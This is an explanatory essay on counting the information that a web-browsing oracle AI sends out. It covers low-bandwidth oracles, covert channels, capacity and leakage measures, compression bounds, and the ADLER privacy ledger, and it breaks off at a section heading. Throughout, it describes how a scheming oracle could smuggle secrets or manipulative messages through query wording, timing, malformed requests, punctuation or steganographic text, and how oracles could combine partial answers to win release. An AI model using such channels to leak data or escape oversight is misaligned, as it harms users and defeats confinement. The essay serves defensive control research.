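# Counting all the information a web-browsing oracle AI sends out

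## What a low-bandwidth oracle is and what changes when it can browse

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system intended only to answer questions, leaving any action to people. The idea responds to a worry that a very capable AI acting freely could do great harm if its goals differ from its builders' goals. A low-bandwidth oracle must also choose its answer from a limited set, so the answer carries few bits of information and leaves little room for a manipulative message.

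That limit is easy to check when the answer is the only thing that leaves the machine. An oracle that can search the web also sends out queries and page requests, which people other than the user can see. A limit on the answer then covers only a small part of what the system sends.

### The case for oracles and its weak point

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an oracle as a confined AI with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. One of its arguments for building such a system is that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to act on different principles, but could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This short specification should be far easier to get right than a full account of what people want.

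The weak point is that text alone can persuade someone. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this informally by playing a boxed AI against five human gatekeepers, who stood to earn $10 by refusing to open the box. Three of them let the "AI" out. Five games between people prove little about machines, but they suggest a text-only connection is a weak barrier. One countermeasure in the same paper is to limit the oracle's output. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need much longer to manipulate anyone. But each further question gives it another chance to pass on a hidden message, and so does a richer answer format, such as a probability to three significant figures.

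Researchers are still developing the idea. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a Predictor that estimates how probable statements about the world are and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. Any goal-directed work is done by a separate scaffold, which is code that calls the Predictor and possibly other tools. A search tool would therefore be part of the scaffold, while their safety argument covers only the Predictor. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the question of whether anyone could build a truly isolated oracle. It also repeats Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 objection that isolation offers little protection if the AI's goals conflict with its users' interests.

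### The low-bandwidth design

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) bases its low-bandwidth oracle on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, escape brings it the highest possible reward, and at least one of its possible outputs, labelled *e*, would lead to its release. An oracle free to say anything will choose *e*. To exclude *e*, the designers write a list *L* of answers they have judged safe, and the oracle can only select one of them. In the extreme case, *L* contains only "yes" and "no".

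For questions that need freer answers, the designers can estimate *K*, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit only messages shorter than *K*. The paper gives no procedure for estimating *K*.

The oracle also needs a reason to answer well. In one example *L* is a list of companies, and the implicit question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle's reward is

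R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where *o* is the company it names, *r(o)* is that company's rank at the end of the week and |*L*| is the number of companies. With 32 companies, naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. The episode then ends.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that reward stay within one episode. The oracle must optimize only the reward for its next output, not the state of the world after many questions. Otherwise it could give a series of individually safe answers that are dangerous in combination. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, also required entrants to use one run per episode and settle the reward before the episode closed.

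A similar danger arises when several oracles share a question. Suppose the designers trust any 5-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the remaining 5. Each oracle still chooses from *L*, but the reader now receives a pair of answers from *L* × *L*, which has 32 × 32 = 1,024 members. Some of these pairs may be unsafe even if every answer in *L* is safe by itself. If the designers can verify the first half of the answer separately, they can run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before running the second. But if they can only judge the halves together, each oracle can supply part of a harmful message, and both gain if the message gets them released.

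Even one answer from a short list can matter a great deal, because people act on what they read. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the reply. A forecast of 0.1 may come true by discouraging everyone, and one of 0.9 may come true by attracting money and effort. Choosing between those two numbers takes one bit. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

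The whole analysis assumes perfect confinement, meaning that the AI can affect the world only through its answers, over a single output channel. Under that assumption, counting the information in the answer is enough. Each web search breaks the assumption by sending out information that isn't part of the answer. Browsing also brings the *L* × *L* problem inside a single episode. The oracle sends many messages before anyone can judge the answer they serve, so nobody can settle the reward for one search query before the next one goes out.

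### What leaves before the answer does

Ordinary products already follow this sequence. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then send other providers a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". ChatGPT chose the term "CHS-114", which the researcher never typed. It may also use saved memories when it writes a query, so that a request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for vegan ones in San Francisco. Microsoft describes a similar step in Copilot, which turns the user's prompt into a short query for Bing.

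For business and education customers, OpenAI detaches queries from the user before sending them to Bing. This hides the user's identity, but Bing still receives the content of the queries.

Next the system opens pages, and each request sends the page's full address to the website that hosts it. Websites commonly log these addresses, and an address can contain private data, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. A request may run in the background, for instance to load an image, so a user can read a harmless answer without learning that anything else left the system. Websites can also record much more than addresses. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a tool that identifies visiting AI agents from the timing of their requests, the details of their encrypted connections and web requests, and their behaviour on the page. The tool doesn't require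 installing anything on the visitor's side.

A network operator, such as an internet provider or a company's firewall, sees less of each request but may see all of them. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied research agents that run on a user's own machine and visit 70 to 140 domains for each question. Their simulated eavesdropper could see domain names, the order and timing of visits, and packet sizes, but no queries, full addresses or page contents. A model they trained to guess the user's question from these patterns recovered over 73% of the questions' functional and subject-matter content, by their own measure of similarity. The main result assumes that the eavesdropper watches the whole session and that the user has no VPN or encrypted domain lookup, but the attack remained effective when the researchers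 hid 40% of the visits.

| What leaves the system | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| The words of each search query, sometimes with a rough location | The search provider |
| The full address of each page, and of images or files that load with it | The website |
| Clicks, scrolling, pauses and technical details of the connection | The website |
| The domains visited, with the order, timing and size of the traffic | The network operator |
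| Requests that fail or arrive malformed | The server that receives them |
| The answer | The user |

Each person or organisation in the right-hand column is an observer, meaning anyone who sees part of what leaves the system. Each feature on the left is a channel if the system can vary it. The agents that Jeong and colleagues studied revealed their questions unintentionally, through their ordinary work. A system that varied the same features on purpose could send information unrelated to the question, including the contents of private files it had read.

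### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced this difficulty long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants it to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and pointed out that it is harder than catching bad work, because a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally leaves the customer no evidence. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, later applied the term to AI as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem".

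Lampson listed several ways a service can leak data. It can write to a file that its owner reads later. It can encode data in the bill it sends, since the owner must get a copy, though a restricted bill format limits this to "a few bits or tens of bits". It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can read the data from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all", and called the bill a legitimate channel. A browsing oracle has both kinds. Its answer and the words of its queries are meant to carry information. The time at which it sends each query is not, but an observer with a clock can still read something from it.

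The simplest defence is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical, and it would not work for an oracle that has to search to be useful. Under his preferred rule, masking, the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. A trusted supervisor enforces the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Because enforcement may take a lot of resources, Lampson mentioned a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels. An information budget for a browsing oracle takes this approach, but it cannot include a channel that nobody has noticed, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

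### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

Setting such a bound requires a unit and a way to measure. Both come from information theory, which Shannon (1948) extended in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to include noise and the statistical structure of messages.

A **bit** is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits, so choosing one of 32 such answers takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

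**Entropy** is the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. If the possible values of an outcome *X* have probabilities *p*, its entropy is H(X) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. An oracle that replies "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per answer. This is less than the 1 bit it would have if both replies were equally likely, because an observer can usually guess the reply.

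**Mutual information** is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of *X*, or the uncertainty about it, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If a secret has four equally likely values, its entropy is 2 bits. A query that shows only whether the value is one of the first two or one of the last two has 1 bit of mutual information with the secret.

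**Capacity** is the highest mutual information between a channel's input and output, over every possible way of using the channel. If an observer misreads a binary signal 10% of the time, at random, the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per use. Noise lowers capacity without eliminating it. Lampson similarly noted that variations in machine speed, however faint, can carry a reliable message if the sender accepts a low rate.

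Entropy and mutual information depend on how the system behaves, which can change. The oracle that replies "yes" nine times in ten could switch to an even split and convey a full bit each time. Capacity already allows for that switch, so it is the natural measure for a system that might be working against its users.

### A worked session

One example is enough to show how the counting works. A company gives a browsing oracle its confidential laboratory notes and asks which of 32 compounds it should test next. The session has these features:

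- The oracle picks its answer from the 32 permitted answers.
- It sends 10 search queries, each of exactly eight words from a 50,000-word vocabulary.
- It fetches 10 pages, picking each from a list of ten search results.
- It sends these 20 requests in any of 600 one-second slots, at most one per slot.
- It makes each request either well formed or deliberately malformed.

The company sees the answer. The search provider receives the queries, the websites receive the page requests sent to them, and the network operator can see when all 20 requests go out. Each of the eight words in a query can be any of the 50,000, because an oracle trying to send a message would not need to write sensible searches. Query length is fixed so that the oracle cannot also send information by varying the number of words. The 600 slots cover ten minutes, and 10 page fetches is low compared with the 70 to 140 domains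 that Jeong and colleagues observed for a single question.

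## Choosing what to count: the observer, the secret and the unit

In the worked session, the number of bits in the oracle's 20 requests and one answer depends on who is watching, what the company fears and how it measures information. The company has to settle these points before counting, because a budget that protects a password may do little to stop an oracle from manipulating people.

### Drawing the boundary and listing the observers

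The company first draws a boundary, then counts only the information that crosses it. In the worked session, the natural boundary surrounds the oracle, the laboratory notes and a gateway, which is the trusted component that every outgoing request and answer must pass through. This works if the company runs the oracle on its own machines. If it rents the model from a cloud provider, the provider receives the notes along with the question. The company must then either trust the provider and place it inside the boundary, or accept that the notes have already left.

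Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, studied a compromise between these arrangements. A small model on the user's device reads the private documents, while a larger model in the cloud receives only what the user has approved, such as the question. In one common version, the small model drafts the next few words, and the cloud model checks them and replaces the first one it rejects. The researchers hid a random six-digit code in some documents and asked for it in 48 sessions. No answer contained the code, so a user who checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong, but in five sessions all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts.

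The next step is to list everyone outside the boundary who sees something cross it. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) provides useful categories for this list. Besides the recipient of a message, it includes intermediaries, which sit between sender and recipient, and enablers, which help without being on the message's path. A domain name server, which looks up a website's network address, is an enabler. The paper uses "observer" only for parties with at least tacit permission to see the traffic, and calls anyone who listens without permission an eavesdropper. An information budget has to include both, since an eavesdropper can read the same bits.

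| Observer | What it sees in the worked session |
|---|---|
| The company, as user | The answer, and the request log if the gateway keeps one |
| The search provider | The words and arrival times of all 10 queries |
| Each website | The addresses and arrival times of requests for its own pages |
| The domain name server | Which sites the oracle looks up, and when |
| The network operator | The domains, sizes, order and timing of all 20 requests |
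| An eavesdropper | Whatever passes the point where it listens |
| Anyone who gets data from the others | Whatever they pass on |

The last row is easy to overlook. In November 2025, heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reported that two consultants had found what looked like ChatGPT users' prompts in this Google tool, which shows website owners the searches in which their site appeared. According to TechSpot, the consultants concluded that some ChatGPT sessions had sent prompts to Google with an OpenAI web address at the front, that Google had split the address into ordinary search words, and that the owners of sites that ranked highly for those words saw the prompts. OpenAI did not directly confirm this account, but said it had fixed an error. A list that named Google as the only reader of these queries would have left out the site owners.

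### When observers pool what they see

A separate limit for each observer can miss a leak entirely. Suppose the search provider sees one random bit. A website sees the same bit if the answer to a secret question is "no", and the opposite bit if it is "yes". Each of them sees only a fair coin toss, so the leakage to each is 0 bits. But if they compare their bits, they learn the secret, so the leakage to the pair is 1 bit.

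Some privacy systems depend on observers not pooling what they see. *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, by Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood, describes how spreading data across several parties can separate a user's identity from the user's data. OpenAI does something similar when it detaches business customers' queries from the user before sending them to Bing. The first limit the paper lists is collusion between the parties. Separation also does little against an oracle that aims to influence people, because its message has to reach only one reader, who may not care who sent it.

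A single observer can also combine many messages. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. Their simulated observer saw every web query in order, but no documents, reasoning or answers. In one example, the agent sent two queries about the growth of a shop's online traffic in 2020 and a third, on a different question, that contained the figure 15%. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest that the shop's traffic grew by 15%. Gurung and colleagues call their setting a stress test because they did not try observers who see only some of the queries or a mixture from several users.

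The pool can also grow over time. When Jeong and colleagues gave their eavesdropper several sessions from the same simulated user, it recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits from browsing patterns alone. Unless the company has good evidence that observers cannot share data, it should start by assuming a single outside observer who sees everything that crosses the boundary. This may overstate the danger from any one observer, but it ensures that the company doesn't overlook a secret whose pieces are spread among several.

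### Capacity: how many traces an observer can tell apart

A trace is everything a given observer sees in one session, including times and failures. If the observer can tell *N* possible traces apart, the capacity is

C = log₂ N.

An oracle that may open one of three pages, or none, has four possible traces, so its capacity is 2 bits. We can calculate this without naming a secret, estimating how often the oracle opens each page, or guessing its intentions.

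Browsing complicates the count because outsiders reply. A search provider that returns 100 results gives the oracle more pages to choose from than one that returns ten. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proved that the capacity of a deterministic system, whose output follows entirely from the two sides' choices, is the logarithm of the largest number of outputs the observer could see while following any one strategy. The company must therefore count under the replies that give its oracle the most options. To keep this simple, the worked session fixes every list at ten results. Many language models also choose words partly at random, but randomness cannot push the capacity above log₂ *N*.

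Mestel also showed that capacity limits what an observer can learn about any related secret, even if nobody has specified how the secret affects the system. With *N* traces, the observer's average chance of guessing the secret in one try can rise at most *N*-fold. For example, a capacity of 10 bits allows 1,024 traces, which could raise the chance of guessing a random six-digit code from one in a million to at most about one in a thousand.

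A capacity of zero is not a realistic aim. Metere (2026) points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. A more practical drawback is that capacity counts useful work and misuse alike. If the oracle can choose from a million possible queries, each query counts as about 20 bits, however sensible it is, so a strict budget could run out before the oracle finishes its research.

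### Leakage: how much a trace reveals about a named secret

Leakage is a narrower quantity. It is how much the trace *T* reveals about a secret *S* that the company specifies. The usual measure is the mutual information between them, I(S;T).

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, applied this measure to attackers who question a language model, for instance to recover its hidden instructions. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities it gave to possible words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. Leakage therefore depends heavily on what crosses the boundary. Their formula for the smallest number of queries an attacker needs is less reliable. If a reply equals the yes-or-no fact the attacker wants, one query is enough, but the formula's minimum keeps rising as the permitted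 error approaches zero.

The result also depends on which secret the company names. Gurung and colleagues listed private questions and answers from each company's documents, then tested whether the observer could work out what the agent was researching, answer the private questions when asked, and state private facts without seeing the questions. They counted a task as a leak if the observer got any private answer or fact at least partly right. By this standard, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct leaked in 34.0% of tasks. Training it only to complete tasks raised the figure to 51.8%, while adding a penalty for queries that revealed private information lowered it to 6.5%.

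Training with the penalty also reduced the share of queries naming the company from 42.9% to 16.8%. This may help little against an observer who already knows who is asking, such as a search provider where the company has an account.

These percentages measure the success of one guesser, an AI model called StepFun-3.5-Flash, which also judged the guesses. When Claude Opus 4.7 did both jobs on a set of 100 tasks, the untrained model's leak rate rose from 38.3% to 52.0%. A still better guesser might find more, so such a test can show that a secret is leaking but cannot set an upper limit on how much.

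### Smith's two programs

Mutual information has another weakness, even when someone calculates it exactly. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, demonstrated it in 2009 with a pair of short programs. Suppose the secret is a 64-bit number and every value is equally likely. The "jackpot" program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1. The "last digits" program always prints the secret's last nine binary digits. (The names are added here for convenience.)

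The jackpot program prints 1 on seven-eighths of the secrets, which contributes (7/8) log₂(8/7), or about 0.17 bits. On the remaining eighth it prints a full 64-bit number, which contributes 64/8 = 8 bits. Its total leakage is 8.17 bits, which matches the figure in *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013). The last-digits program leaks 9 bits, so it is worse by Shannon's measure. But an observer of the jackpot program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the last-digits program still has 55 unknown bits and a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance (about 1 in 36 quadrillion) of guessing the secret in one try.

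Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. Let V(S) be the probability of the most likely secret, which is the observer's best chance of guessing it in one try before seeing anything. Let V(S|T) be the average chance after seeing the trace. **Min-entropy leakage** is

log₂ [V(S|T) / V(S)].

For a deterministic program and a secret whose values are all equally likely, this equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The jackpot program has 2⁶¹ + 1 outputs and leaks about 61 bits, while the last-digits program has 2⁹ and leaks 9 bits, so the ranking now matches the risk that a single guess is correct.

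*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* notes that researchers have debated the choice between the two measures for years. One objection, raised in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011), is that a different distribution of secrets can reverse Smith's ranking. If the observer already knows that the secret is not a multiple of eight, the jackpot program always prints 1 and reveals nothing, while the last-digits program still narrows the search.

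Smith also acknowledged that one number cannot describe every threat. A program that reveals all but the last three binary digits leaks 61 bits, almost exactly as much as the jackpot program, but it is clearly worse if the observer can make eight guesses. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the jackpot program might be worse, because its observer knows when the guess is certain. The number also doesn't show the effect of repetition. Asking whether a secret equals a particular number leaks 1 bit, and so does asking whether it is larger than that number, but ten equality tests can divide the possible secrets into at most 11 groups, while ten comparisons can divide them into 1,024.

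*Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) therefore recommends min-entropy for the most likely secret and measures based on guesswork for an attacker with several tries. A more general measure, *g*-leakage, lets the analyst assign a value to each possible guess. That would suit the laboratory notes in the worked session, because a competitor could profit from learning about one promising compound. A measure that counts only a perfect guess at the whole file would miss most of the harm.

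### A low average with a high worst case

The measures can differ widely. Suppose the notes contain a random six-digit code, which carries 19.9 bits. The oracle sends the code in a randomly chosen 1% of sessions and the same harmless query in the rest.

The mutual information is about 0.2 bits per session (1% of 19.9 bits), which looks negligible. The chance of guessing the code rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred, so the min-entropy leakage is 13.3 bits. The capacity is log₂ 1,000,001, or 19.9 bits, enough for the whole code.

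Even 13.3 bits is an average over good and bad sessions. In a bad session the observer reads the code. The 1% also depends on the oracle's behavior, and it could rise once testing is over. Both leakage figures would then be useless as forecasts, but the capacity would stay the same.

### Departure from a reference process

The company could instead compare what the oracle sends with what it would have sent without the notes. A reference process is a model of that behaviour. If it gives each possible trace *t* a probability Q(t), and the oracle with access to the private data gives it P(t), the departure is

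D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log₂ [P(t) / Q(t)].

Suppose that, without the notes, the oracle would choose among four queries with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the notes leave these probabilities unchanged, the charge is zero. If they make the oracle certain to send a particular query, the charge is larger the less likely that query was without them: 1 bit for the most likely query and 3 bits for either of the least likely. The capacity is 2 bits in every case, so a single charge can be above or below it.

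This approach suits an oracle that needs many ordinary queries to do its job, and Yuan and colleagues have built a working ledger on it. But their basic guarantee is an average too. They state their budgets in nats, a unit worth about 1.44 bits. Under a budget of 4 nats, or 5.8 bits, the chance of guessing a random six-digit code could be as high as 34%. A system with only 54 possible traces has a capacity of just under 5.8 bits, but it can raise that chance to no more than 54 in a million. The two limits are nearly equal in bits, but the first allows a risk about 6,000 times greater. Yuan and colleagues also leave out timing, so a leak through the pauses between messages would not count against the budget.

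### Stealing a secret and steering the world

Leakage is the quantity that matters if the concern is data theft. Twenty bits could contain the complete access code to a company's files or a few facts that anyone can look up, and the capacity used is the same either way. Measuring leakage lets the company protect the code more strictly. If the company cannot rely on the oracle's past behaviour as a guide, it can still use capacity as an upper limit on leakage, because the oracle cannot leak more bits of a secret than the channel can carry.

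A message can also do harm by influencing its recipient, even if it contains no secret. The dangerous output *e* in Armstrong and O'Rorke's analysis leads to the oracle's release because of its effect on whoever receives it. An oracle with no private data could produce such a message while leaking nothing about any company secret. Similarly, in Heitzig's example of the startup founder, an oracle could pick the discouraging forecast purely for its effect on investors, without revealing anything in the founder's files.

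A reference process has the same blind spot. If the oracle would send a manipulative message with or without the notes, the message matches the reference and adds nothing to the count. The company could avoid this by building its reference from a system it trusts, but it would then need a separate reason to trust that system.

Capacity does limit influence. If the outside world responds only to what crosses the boundary, an oracle with *N* possible traces can choose among at most *N* courses of events, whatever its goals. This follows from the count itself, not from Mestel's theorems, which concern guessing secrets. The limit doesn't make the remaining options safe, since one bit was enough to choose between the founder's two forecasts. How much danger each extra bit adds is a separate question about the size of the budget.

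| Quantity | What the company must specify, besides the observers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Which traces the observers can tell apart | Charges useful work and misuse alike |
| Leakage | The secret, what observers already know and how the oracle behaves | Misses harm that involves no secret |
| Departure from a reference process | What the oracle would send without the private data | Misses harmful messages that the reference would also send |

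Which observers matter also depends on the fear. The company using the oracle already has its own laboratory notes, so when the oracle picks one of 32 compounds, its answer leaks 0 bits of the notes to the company. But the answer can still send the company's researchers after the wrong compound, so it counts as the full 5 bits when we measure influence.

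## Counting the bits in the answer

In the worked session, the oracle's choice among 32 compounds carries 5 bits. This count is correct only if the company fixes the list before the oracle reads the laboratory notes and the oracle sends only its choice. Small additions to the answer can carry more bits than the choice itself.

### Lists, refusals and the moment of reply

Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank answer in their list *L*, so that the oracle can decline to reply. If the blank is one of the 32 entries, the count stays at 5 bits. If it is an extra entry, there are 33 options and the count rises to 5.04 bits.

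Other additions to the answer carry more bits. A confidence level from 0 to 100% has 101 possible values and adds 6.7 bits. Ranking the three best compounds instead of naming one gives 32 × 31 × 30 = 29,760 possible answers, or 14.9 bits. If the oracle names a single compound but may reply in any of the 600 one-second slots, the timing adds log₂ 600 = 9.2 bits, nearly twice the 5 bits from the compound itself. The total in the worked session stays at 5 bits because the gateway holds the answer until the ten minutes are over.

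A refusal uses little capacity, but it can reveal a lot about a secret. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, studied databases that refuse a query when the true answer would expose someone's data. Suppose a database reports that three salaries add up to $150,000, then refuses to give the highest. The highest must be at least $50,000. If it were more, giving it would not reveal what any particular person earns, so the database would have no reason to refuse. The refusal therefore shows that all three people earn exactly $50,000. Under their remedy, simulatable auditing, the database decides whether to refuse using only what the person asking already knows, without consulting the true answer. A filter that blocks an oracle's answer for containing a confidential figure has the same flaw as the salary database, because the block reveals that the figure was there.

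### Free text, counted by length

Many questions need an explanation, not a choice from a list. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the answer can have up to *n* of them, the oracle has about *Vⁿ* possible answers, and the capacity is about

n log₂ V bits.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, which gives 16.6 bits per token. At that rate, a 300-token answer, roughly two paragraphs, could carry up to 4,984 bits, almost a thousand times as much as the choice of compound. This bound holds for any oracle because it counts every possible sequence of 300 tokens, including gibberish.

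The company should count every answer as if it were the longest permitted, even if the oracle writes a shorter one. Allowing any length up to 300 tokens adds only about 0.00001 bits to the count for answers of exactly 300 tokens, because those far outnumber all the shorter ones. If the ledger counted only the tokens used, the oracle could send uncounted information through its choice of length. With 301 possible lengths, including an empty answer, that choice could carry 8.2 bits.

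### Free text, counted by compression

Almost all strings of 300 tokens are nonsense that no user would want, so a tighter bound counts few bits for predictable text and many for surprising text. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed this kind of encoding for a related problem, stopping thieves from copying a strong AI model out of a data centre. A weaker model, whose theft the developer could accept, runs both inside and outside the centre. The copy inside helps compress the strong model's replies, and the identical copy outside restores them exactly. Only the compressed version counts against the upload limit, and the proposal counts side channels such as message timing separately.

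The method is called arithmetic coding. If the fixed model gives an answer *y* the probability Q(y), the code for that answer is about

−log₂ Q(y) bits

long. A token that the model expects with 99% probability adds only 0.01 bits, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds 10 bits.

This is a valid bound because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to at most 1. No more than eight answers can each have a probability of 1/8 or higher, and in general no more than 2ⁿ answers can each have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ or higher. If the gateway blocks every answer less likely than that, the oracle is choosing from at most 2ⁿ texts, so its answer carries at most *n* bits. The block itself is one more option and adds a tiny amount. The bound depends only on the number of options, so it holds however clever the sender is. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg,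 Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to limit how much of a stolen model an attacker could hide in ordinary replies.

The company has to choose the encoding model in advance, because an oracle that could choose or retrain the model would pick one that assigned its message a high probability. The model also must not have access to the laboratory notes, or a secret copied from them would be predictable and add almost nothing to the count. It has to assign a probability to stopping after each token, so that the count includes the information in the answer's length as well as in its words.

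The saving is large for ordinary text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues encoded real chatbot conversations with an open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and needed on average 18% of the bits given by the length bound. Adapting the model to the topic of each conversation reduced this to 9%. At those ratios, the 300-token answer would need roughly 900 or 450 bits. Before adaptation, the ratio was 11% for role-play and fiction but 28% for code. These results are well short of the hundredfold reduction that Redwood Research had thought plausible, partly on the grounds that a developer could train the two models to resemble each other.

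The compression bound is sometimes the larger one. A string of random tokens would take more than 16.6 bits per token, because the model assigns a low probability to nearly all of them. The ledger can count the smaller of the two bounds, plus 1 bit to record which one it used.

Ordinary-looking text can still contain hidden messages when the count is lower. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that existing methods of hiding data in a language model's output can carry almost as many bits as the text has entropy. An oracle with a 450-bit limit could therefore write a fluent, relevant answer and use most of the 450 bits for a hidden message.

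The limit can be much lower if a trusted model does the writing. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, draft a solution to a problem and ask ten yes-or-no questions about it. A larger model, Claude Opus, answered them, and Haiku revised its draft. The reader receives a full written solution, but Opus has chosen among at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of it, so it contributes at most 10 bits. With Opus's answers, Haiku corrected 23% of the arithmetic word problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong. Haiku corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from checking its work again. The difference was also small on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, where Haiku corrected 7.9% with Opus's answers and 6.5% with its own. Opus could see the correct answers in these trials, so ten bits from an oracle without them might help even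 less.

### Same meaning, different wording

A reader who checks only the meaning of an answer will miss much of the information it can carry. If a report has five sentences and the oracle can phrase each in six equally good ways, it can choose among 6⁵ = 7,776 reports that all recommend the same compound. The choice of wording can therefore carry 12.9 bits in addition to the 5 bits of content.

Formatting can also carry information. Language Log's *Morse code in straight vs. curly quotes* relays a 2019 news report about Genius, a song-lyrics website that accused Google of copying its pages. Genius said it had arranged straight and curly apostrophes to spell "Red Handed" in Morse code. The phrase takes 22 dots and dashes, so the apostrophes carried 22 bits without changing any words in the lyrics.

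The compression bound covers such signals because it is calculated from the exact text, including the punctuation. If the fixed model assigns a 99% probability to a straight apostrophe, 22 straight ones take 0.3 bits. If half are curly, the 22 take about 73 bits, over three times what the hidden message contains. For an answer chosen from a list, the company can avoid the problem by having the oracle pass on only an entry's number, which the gateway turns into a standard sentence. A gateway can also rewrite free text to remove hidden signals, but somebody has to test whether the rewriting works.

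Text can carry a signal that nobody can locate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments on subliminal learning in which researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although the data never mentioned them. According to the paper's title, the effect is an artifact of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. A person reading the numbers would not be affected as the second model was, but the result shows that inspecting text for forbidden content cannot replace counting its bits.

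### How ADLER charges for private data

Both bounds on free text count everything in the answer. In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues published ADLER (Answer-only Decoding with Ledgered Exponential Reweighting), a ledger that counts only departures from a reference process. The local model and the cloud model write the answer together. The public view is the material that the user lets the cloud see.

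1. The device sends the public view, which may be just the question.
2. The cloud model sends back its most likely continuation, up to eight tokens at a time, with the probabilities of its 64 leading candidates at each position.
3. From these the device builds a public reference, which is a probability for every possible next token that doesn't depend on the private document. Tokens outside the top 64 share what is left.
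4. The local model scores each token. In the tests on arithmetic, the score measures how much likelier the token becomes when the local model can read the private data.
5. The device shifts the public reference towards the tokens with high scores, as far as the remaining budget allows, and deducts the charge.
6. It draws a token at random from the shifted probabilities. If this matches the cloud's token, the device moves on to the next position. At the first mismatch, or when the eight tokens run out, it sends the cloud the answer so far and asks for a new continuation.

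The shift in step 5 multiplies each token's reference probability p̃(x) by e^{λs(x)}, where *s(x)* is the token's score and λ is a number from 0 to 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The charge is the departure D(μ‖p̃) of the shifted probabilities μ from the reference.

For example, a user asks whether they can afford a $5,000 transfer. The cloud, which can't see the bank statement, gives a probability of 0.8 to "It", as in "It depends on your balance", and 0.2 to "Yes". The statement shows plenty of money, and at full strength (λ = 1) the score multiplies the weight of "Yes" by 16. The probabilities become 0.2 for "It" and 0.8 for "Yes", and the charge is

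0.8 log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

If only 0.32 bits remained in the budget, the device would have to stop at λ = 1/2, which makes the two words equally likely. That would use up the budget, so every later token would come from the public reference and the bank statement would have no further influence.

### What the theorems bound

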